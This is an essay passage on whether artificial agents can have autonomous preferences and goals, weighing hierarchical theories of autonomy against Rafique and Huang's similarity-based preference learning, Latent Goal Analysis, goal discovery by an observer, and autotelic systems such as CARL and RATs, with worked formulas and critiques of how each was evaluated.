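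Suppose the designer adds a preference that entertainment should never outweigh cleanliness on weekdays, and lets the assistant change its own weights accordingly. That preference at least has the structure of a second-order volition. On Frankfurt's view, it doesn't matter that a programmer put it there, because the origin of a desire is irrelevant. But his 1971 paper, as quoted in course notes from Pomona College, adds a condition for freedom of the will. The person must bring the will into line with the second-order volition, and the match must not be just "a happy chance". An assistant that adjusts its own weights might meet this condition, but one whose designer set matching weights in the factory would not.

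The obvious objection is manipulation. If a hypnotist implants both a desire and the volition that endorses it, the victim passes Frankfurt's test, but hardly anyone would call the victim autonomous. A programmer seems to be in much the same position, so this objection partly restores the case for Rafique and Huang's step 2. A hypnotist does interfere with someone who already had other desires, while a programmer creates the agent. But it isn't obvious why creating an agent with the desired values should leave it more autonomous than changing its values later.

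John Christman replies that a desire's history matters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, he requires that the person would not reject the desire after reflecting on how it came about. Suppose the manufacturer made the assistant value shiny floors highly to sell more polish. An assistant that could discover this and lower the value would have some independence from the manufacturer, and if it discovered this and kept the value, the preference would more plausibly be its own. Christman also requires the ability to reflect in a minimally rational way, so an assistant that lacks this ability doesn't qualify just because it never objects.

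His account also has difficulties. Someone may endorse a desire but not the way they came to have it, like an adult who loves the piano but resents the parents who forced her to practise. It would be odd to say that she doesn't play autonomously now. A person may also freely choose to give up their autonomy, in which case they are no longer autonomous even though nothing was wrong with how they came to be that way.

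The other main objection is a regress. If a second-order volition gives a desire its authority, something must give that volition its own authority. A third-order volition could do so, but it would need a fourth-order one, and so on. If the series stops, the stopping point seems arbitrary, as Gary Watson argued in 1975. Frankfurt replied that the series can end in a decisive commitment, which a person makes without reservation, seeing no reason to deliberate further. Later he appealed to satisfaction with one's motives, meaning an absence of restlessness or resistance.

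Frankfurt's reply is plausible for people, who can be restless, but a program can meet its condition too easily, because an agent that cannot resist its motives will show no resistance to any of them. For artificial agents, the reply would also have to require that the agent could have resisted. Even then, the agent has not endorsed its top-level commitment from any higher level, so its autonomy seems to begin with something it does not hold autonomously. Philosophers call this the ab initio problem. Marilyn Friedman avoids it by rejecting the idea of a top level. On her view, desires of different orders should fit together, and the higher ones have no special authority.

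*Disputing Autonomy* (2008) divides hierarchical theories into two groups by how they answer the regress. In structural theories, such as Frankfurt's and Bratman's, autonomy depends on how a person's attitudes fit together now. In procedural theories, such as Christman's and Dworkin's, it depends on how the person reflects on those attitudes or came to have them. Procedural theories seem better suited to artificial agents, because a designer can build in almost any structure, including one in which every preference is endorsed by another, but it is harder to fake a process of reflection that could have come out differently.

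In his later work, Dworkin holds that autonomous people need some ability to change their preferences and to make them effective in action, but need not actually endorse their motives. Goal generation helps make preferences effective by turning them into goals the agent works towards. It doesn't help the agent change its preferences, because selecting goals from them leaves them as they were.

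## Can an agent acquire preferences it was not given?

To acquire a new preference, an agent has to add to its list of preferred states. Rafique and Huang think people do this by feeling. For example, someone who finds a dirty table unpleasant comes to prefer a clean one. Artificial agents can't feel, so Rafique and Huang don't expect them to generate preferences from scratch. They propose instead that an agent derive new preferences from its programmed ones, which already contain information about what satisfies its motivations. If a clean floor satisfies a motivation for cleanliness, a clean table top probably does too, since both have a surface.

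### Copying from the most similar object

Their paper in the Dix and Witteveen proceedings turns this idea into a procedure. The agent describes every object by attributes and their values. Milk, for instance, has a use (drinking) and a storage temperature (4 degrees). When the agent meets a new object, it picks an attribute for which it has no preferred value yet. It then finds the most similar known object that has this attribute and copies that object's preference, including the desired value and the contribution to a motivation.

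How similar two objects are depends on the question, so sorting them into classes beforehand would not work. A chair with a leather seat would be classed with other chairs, but a leather sofa is a better guide than a wooden chair to how it should be cleaned. The designer therefore writes "attribute weighting rules", which specify how much each attribute matters for a given question. For example, material matters a lot for how to clean an object. Price hardly matters for that, but it does matter for whether to buy the object. For each question $c$, the attribute weights $w_a^c$ add up to 1.

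The agent then calculates two numbers for each pair of objects $X$ and $Y$. One is a distance over the $k$ attributes that they share, not counting the attribute in question:

$$D^c(X,Y)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{a=1}^{k} w_a^c\, d_a(X,Y)^2}$$

Here $d_a$ is the difference between the two values of attribute $a$. If the values are words, it is 0 when they match and 1 when they don't. If they are numbers, it is the gap between them divided by the larger one. The other number compares how many attributes the objects share with how many only one of them has:

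$$Sim(X,Y)=\frac{\text{shared}-\text{unshared}}{\text{shared}+\text{unshared}}$$

The overall similarity is the second number minus the first:

$$S(X,Y)=Sim(X,Y)-D^c(X,Y)$$

The agent copies from the single best match rather than taking a vote among several. Rafique and Huang explain that someone may deliberately have different preferences about similar things, such as wanting to own a four-door car but not a two-door one. A vote could miss that distinction.

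Suppose the household assistant meets a new leather chair and has to work out how to clean it. It knows a sofa and a wooden chair. (The figures are only an illustration.)

| | Material | Use | Price | Other attribute | Cleaning method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New chair | Leather | Sitting | 200 | None | ? |
| Sofa | Leather | Sitting | 800 | Cushions: 3 | Leather cream |
| Wooden chair | Wood | Sitting | 100 | Varnish: matt | Wood polish |

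Let the weights be 0.8 for material and 0.1 each for use and price. The new chair differs from the sofa only in price, by $600/800 = 0.75$. It differs from the wooden chair in material, by 1, and in price, by $100/200 = 0.5$. The distances are

$$D(\text{sofa})=\sqrt{\frac{0.1\times 0.75^2}{3}}\approx 0.14 \qquad D(\text{wooden chair})=\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times 1^2+0.1\times 0.5^2}{3}}\approx 0.52$$

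Each known object shares three attributes with the new chair and has one that the new chair lacks, so $Sim$ is $(3-1)/4 = 0.5$ for both. The overall similarity is about 0.36 for the sofa and −0.02 for the wooden chair, so the assistant chooses the leather cream.

If nobody had recorded the wooden chair's varnish, all the chair's attributes would be shared, $Sim$ would rise to 1, and its overall similarity would be 0.48. The chair would score higher than the sofa, and the assistant would put wood polish on leather. This can happen because the weights apply only to the distance. Since they add up to 1, the distance cannot exceed $1/\sqrt{k}$, which is 0.58 with three shared attributes and 0.33 with nine. $Sim$ ignores the weights and ranges from −1 to 1. A gap in an object's description can therefore affect the result more than the most important attribute does. Weighting the unshared attributes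 as well would reduce this problem.

The procedure also has no minimum score. If the wooden chair were the only object with a known cleaning method, the assistant would copy that method even though the chair's similarity is below zero. An assistant that asked a resident whenever the best match was poor would make fewer such mistakes.

Rafique and Huang use the same procedure for task preferences, such as a cleaning method, and for preferred states. To learn that the table top should be clean, the assistant would look for the most similar object whose surface has a preferred state, and might find the floor. A location attribute lets it treat the living room table differently from the store room table.

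### A perfect score on home-made objects

Rafique and Huang tested the procedure in 2010 with 60 known objects and 50 new ones, of the kinds that an assistant might come across in a home. They compared five measures of similarity by how many of the 50 preferences each one got right:

| Measure | Correct out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Distance over all attributes, with a missing value counted as a difference of 1 | 37 |
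| Distance over shared attributes only | 32 |
| Distance over shared attributes, with weights | 30 |
| Shared against unshared attributes, ignoring their values | 30 |
| The last two combined | 50 |

Oddly, the weights made the distance slightly less accurate when it was used alone. Rafique and Huang explain that two very different objects can look alike if they share only a few attributes and happen to have the same values for them. Counting shared attributes prevents this, while the distance can distinguish objects of the same type that counting can't, such as a leather chair and a wooden one with the same list of attributes.

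The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks because Rafique and Huang had no standard data set and made up the objects, starting preferences, weights and correct answers themselves. They call the evaluation preliminary and say that only a thorough test on real data would show how good the measure is in practice. They also used the same 50 objects to compare the measures and pick the winner. The result shows that the combined formula can reproduce its designers' judgements when they also choose which attributes to write down. In a real home, something else would have to supply the descriptions, which Rafique and Huang call the main obstacle. They suggest that a program might one day collect attributes by analysing sentences about objects.

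### The regress objection

Rafique and Huang's argument against goal generation also applies to their own method, because a programmer supplied the first preferences, the motivations, the weights and the formula for copying. Letting the agent learn its weights or motivations would not avoid the problem, because the agent would still need a programmed rule for learning them.

The details of the method make the objection stronger. A learned preference differs from the programmed one it copies only in its object. If the assistant keeps milk at 4 degrees and soup at 60, it will keep wine at 4 or 60, never at 12. It also can't learn to serve a motivation that none of its programmed preferences serves. If it has a motivation for company but no preference about friends, guests or games, it has nothing to copy. Its designer could have written the whole method as one general preference, to keep each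 new thing the way it keeps the most similar known thing. Each learned preference then only applies the general one to another object.

Rafique and Huang can reply that learned preferences let the agent handle more situations without help. But selecting goals does this too, so if that is what autonomy means, they have to give up their original claim. They can keep the claim if autonomy means independence from the designer, but their own method also fails that standard.

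They could also point out that two copies of the same assistant in different homes would end up with different preferences. Learned preferences can serve as models for later ones, so the order in which an assistant encounters things might matter too. After some years, nobody could work out its preferences from the program alone. This is somewhat like the way people acquire tastes, and goal selection alone would not change an agent's preferences in this way. Still, an agent could acquire preferences very different from those it was programmed with and be no better at judging them. Rafique and Huang's agent copies the contribution value along with the preference and never checks it. A person who used wood polish on leather would see the result and stop, but the assistant has no step at which it could find out that a new preference doesn't serve its intended motivation.

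### Goals as summaries of a reward

An agent might instead start with no list of goals. In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a number called a reward, and learns to act in ways that bring more of it. In *Where do goals come from?*, Rolf and Asada (2014) argue that a goal summarises such rewards. A reward only scores what happened, while a goal specifies just the aspect of the world that mattered and the value it should have. They add that a goal is useless to an agent that can't recognise the effects of its own actions, because it has nothing to compare with the goal. An agent therefore has to learn its goals and how to recognise those effects together.

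Their method, Latent Goal Analysis, rewrites the reward $r$ for taking action $a$ in context $c$ as

$$r(c,a) = -\lVert h(c)-f(a)\rVert^2 + e_c(c) + e_a(a)$$

The function $h$ turns the context into a goal, and $f$ turns the action into its outcome. The closer the outcome is to the goal, the higher the reward. The last two terms are remainders, one depending only on the context and the other only on the action. Rolf and Asada prove that this form can express any reward function, or at least approximate any continuous one arbitrarily closely.

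That is less impressive than it sounds, because the remainders can make up much of the reward. Take the reward $r = 2ca$, where $c$ and $a$ are numbers. It equals $-(c-a)^2 + c^2 + a^2$, so it has the required form, with $c$ as the goal, $a$ as the outcome, and $c^2$ and $a^2$ as the remainders. If $c$ is 3, an agent that hits the goal exactly gets 18, but one that overshoots to 5 gets 30. An agent that maximised this reward would not be trying to reach 3. Since there are infinitely many ways to rewrite a reward, Rolf and Asada choose one that keeps the remainders as small as possible. Whether the resulting goal describes what the agent is pursuing still depends on the reward.

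In their main experiment, Rolf and Asada simulated a robot arm with three joints and an object that moved around in view. The reward measured how much the robot could see at once that was visually interesting, and did not include reaching or touching. But the hand and the object were both interesting to look at, so the reward was higher when they were close together. In five runs of a million steps each, the robot learned an $h$ that tracked the object and an $f$ that tracked its own hand. It used both to practise reaching, and its hand came to touch the object every time. Rolf and Asada helped the robot by supplying the positions of the hand and the object as coordinates, among some irrelevant numbers, and by deciding that goals should have two dimensions.

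Rolf and Asada's robot acquired a new preferred state, "hand at the object", that nobody had specified. It did not acquire a new preference ordering, because its reward already ranked every outcome before learning began. Wellman and Doyle define goals in terms of a preference ordering, and the robot does something similar by learning. The designers chose the robot's interest in visual information, which serves as its motivation.

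The method also works when the reward plainly belongs to someone else. Rolf and Asada applied it to a log of 1.6 million visits to Yahoo's front page, where the reward was a click on a news item. When the program's goals had five or more dimensions, its choices would have earned an estimated 2.25 times as many clicks as random ones. Nobody would suppose that the program cared about clicks. Rolf and Asada end by asking whether the reaching robot's goals are its "own". Their method can't settle this, because it treats the robot's reward the same way it treats clicks.

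### Goals found in the agent's own behaviour

Rolf and Asada need a reward to begin with. Botelho, Nunes and colleagues (2015), in *Software Agents with Concerns of Their Own*, start with an agent that has no reward, motivation or goal, and only follows rules. One component carries out the rules while another, the "observer", watches. Whenever the agent finishes a task, the observer notes which changeable facts hold. Facts that hold at the end of every run become the agent's presumed goal:

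$$\textit{Goal} = F_1 \cap F_2 \cap \dots \cap F_n$$

where $F_i$ is the set of changeable facts at the end of run $i$.

Botelho and colleagues tried this with a program that stacks three blocks, A on B on C, on a table with four places, running it from all 120 starting positions. The observer correctly concluded that the agent acts as if it wanted A on B and B on C. The observer also learned what each move requires and changes, and that B must be on C before A goes on B. But it wrongly included in the goal that nothing should be on top of A, which is true at the end of every run only because A is the top block.

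The mistake resembles the side-effect problem. An observer who recorded only how a patient's dental visits ended would find a filled tooth and a sore jaw every time, and could not tell which one the patient had come for. Botelho and colleagues suggest that the agent could run experiments on doubtful items, but they had not yet built this. They also made the task easier by telling the observer when each run had ended and that it had succeeded.

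Discovering a goal is different from adopting it. An agent could describe its behaviour in terms of a goal and still follow its rules exactly as before. It adopts the goal only if the goal shapes what it does. Botelho and colleagues tested adoption on a small scale by giving a planning program the discovered goal and the learned descriptions of the moves. In one run, the original rules had put A on B, taken it off again, put B on C, and put A back on B. Planning removes the detour, reducing the number of moves from four to three.

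The household assistant could gain in the same way. Suppose it follows a timetable and mops every evening at nine. It could notice that its evenings end with a clean floor, adopt that as a goal, and look for another method when the mop breaks. It could then do more unaided, but it would only have recovered the designer's purpose, since the designer had a clean floor in mind when writing the timetable. Like Rolf and Asada's robot, the assistant gains an explicit preferred state, but unlike the robot, it has no motivation behind that state.

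The agent would acquire a preference its designer never intended only by making a mistake. For example, if every evening ended with the lights off, a household assistant might adopt darkness as a goal and start switching off lamps at dinner. No programmer gave it that preference, and no resident asked for it. But it would be strange to call the assistant more autonomous because of this mistake, so a preference must be more than new to count as the agent's own.

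### Goals for practice

Some learning agents, called "autotelic", routinely set themselves goals. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) describes them as able to learn to represent, generate, select and achieve their own goals. Agents vary a good deal in how much of this they do themselves.

Cvjetko, Hartl and colleagues (2026), in *The Artificial Experimentalist*, built a reinforcement learner called CARL that experiments on Lenia, a simulated world in which patterns on a grid grow, move or die out according to a fixed update rule. CARL can add or remove a little material at each step. At the start of each 150-step episode, it sets itself a goal by drawing three things at random: a target for the total mass on the grid, from 0 to 200, a cost for each intervention, from 0 to 0.2, and one of 85 update rules. Its reward at each step is

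$$r = -\sqrt{\frac{|M-\tau|}{N}} - c\cdot[\text{it intervened}]$$

where $M$ is the mass, $\tau$ the target, $N$ the number of cells and $c$ the cost of an intervention. The bracket is 1 if CARL intervened and 0 if it didn't. On a grid of 64 by 64 cells, missing the target by 41 costs about 0.1 per step. If an intervention also costs 0.1, CARL does as well by leaving such a pattern alone as by correcting it perfectly at every step.

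After two million steps of training, CARL could hold the mass near the target under most conditions. It also often produced "solitons", compact patterns that sustain themselves, especially for targets between 100 and 150. For higher targets, it made several solitons whose masses added up to the right amount. Solitons were not part of the reward. Cvjetko and colleagues had expected the penalty for intervening to favour them, but it had little effect on how often they formed.

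So CARL found methods that its designers had not specified in the reward. But the designers fixed the range of possible goals, the probability of drawing each one, and the formula for success. CARL draws its goals at random from that range and has no reason to prefer a target of 120 to one of 80. In another experiment, people steered solitons through a maze by giving a direction to an agent trained in the same way. The agent pursued their goals just as it had pursued the ones it drew itself.

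*Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (Zhang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, RATs, that comes closer to inventing its own tasks. A language model looks at a scene and at the robot's past attempts, then proposes tasks in words rather than choosing from a fixed list. The system picks one to practise using the product of two scores, novelty and learnability. Novelty is $1/\sqrt{n+1}$, where $n$ is the number of times the robot has tried a skill on an object, averaged over the skill-object combinations in the task. Learnability is $4p(1-p)$, where $p$ is an estimate of how often the required skills succeed, and is highest when they succeed half the time. An untried task with even odds scores $1\times 1 = 1$. A task that the robot has tried eight times, with skills that succeed 90% of the time, scores $\tfrac{1}{3}\times 0.36 = 0.12$. The robot writes a program for the chosen task, runs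 it, and saves whatever works in a library of skills. The language model isn't retrained, so this is not reinforcement learning in the usual sense.

After 50 rounds of play, Zhang and colleagues tested the robot in simulation on 60 tasks that it had not practised. They tested the skills both in a standard coding agent and in their full system, which plans, checks its work and retries. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded:

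| | No play | Random play | Play chosen by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard agent | 23.2 | 24.7 | 32.3 |
| Full system | 36.3 | 38.3 | 44.3 |

Choosing tasks by the formula added 6 to 8 points more than choosing them at random, so it matters which goals an agent sets itself. The better planning and checking had a larger effect, adding about 13 points even without play. On a physical robot, the skills raised successes from 24 to 31 out of 80, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

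RATs sets itself goals that no programmer wrote down, but it doesn't keep them. After practising with a drawer, it still has a program for opening drawers, but no preference for open ones. Before the test, Zhang and colleagues switch off the part that proposes tasks, and from then on the robot does what people ask. Its only lasting preference is the formula it was given, which favours tasks that are new and neither too easy nor too hard.

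Related systems differ in whether the agent chooses its own goals. In *MAGELLAN* (2025), a language-model agent predicts how much it would improve by practising each goal and uses these predictions to decide what to work on. It mastered every goal in a test environment called Little-Zoo, where earlier methods failed unless experts supplied a lot of knowledge. The agent selects goals using learning progress in place of a motivation. In *SIMA 2* (2025), an agent for virtual worlds practises tasks set by Google's Gemini model, which also judges the results. These goals are new, but the agent receives them from Gemini, much as an assistant receives requests from a resident.

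### Could a motivation be new?

Rafique and Huang's agent learns preferred states, as do the agents of Rolf and Asada and of Botelho and colleagues. CARL and RATs produce goals and later drop them. None of them acquires a new motivation. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) criticises curious and goal-setting agents in general on the same grounds, because an engineered signal such as novelty or learning progress still defines what counts as progress. It examines instead what an already capable agent does when no such signal marks activities as worthwhile. That would remove the signal during play, but a capable agent has usually had a lot of training, and its habits may reflect whatever its designers rewarded then. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets a stricter standard. It requires an agent's standards of success to arise from the agent's own organisation, and describes this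 as "unrealized".

People seem to acquire motivations. Someone takes up running to lower their blood pressure and, years later, runs because they love it. A programmer could easily give the household assistant a crude version of this, with a rule that turns a preferred state into a motivation in its own right once the assistant has achieved it a hundred times. The assistant would then want a clean floor even if nobody cared about cleanliness any more. That would be a new motivation by Rafique and Huang's definition, but the regress objection would still apply, because the programmer wrote the rule. If anything, the assistant's fixation on floors would make it seem less free.

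The objection applies to the runner too, so it is a poor way to distinguish between designs. A more useful test is whether an agent can discover that an acquired preference was a mistake and drop it. The runner can stop if running becomes miserable. Rafique and Huang's assistant keeps whatever it has copied. RATs retires skills that keep failing, but it does not check whether a task was worth doing. Botelho and colleagues' observer comes closest, because it removes an item from the presumed goal as soon as one run ends without it. However, it only corrects a belief about what the agent has been doing and does not assess whether the agent should continue.
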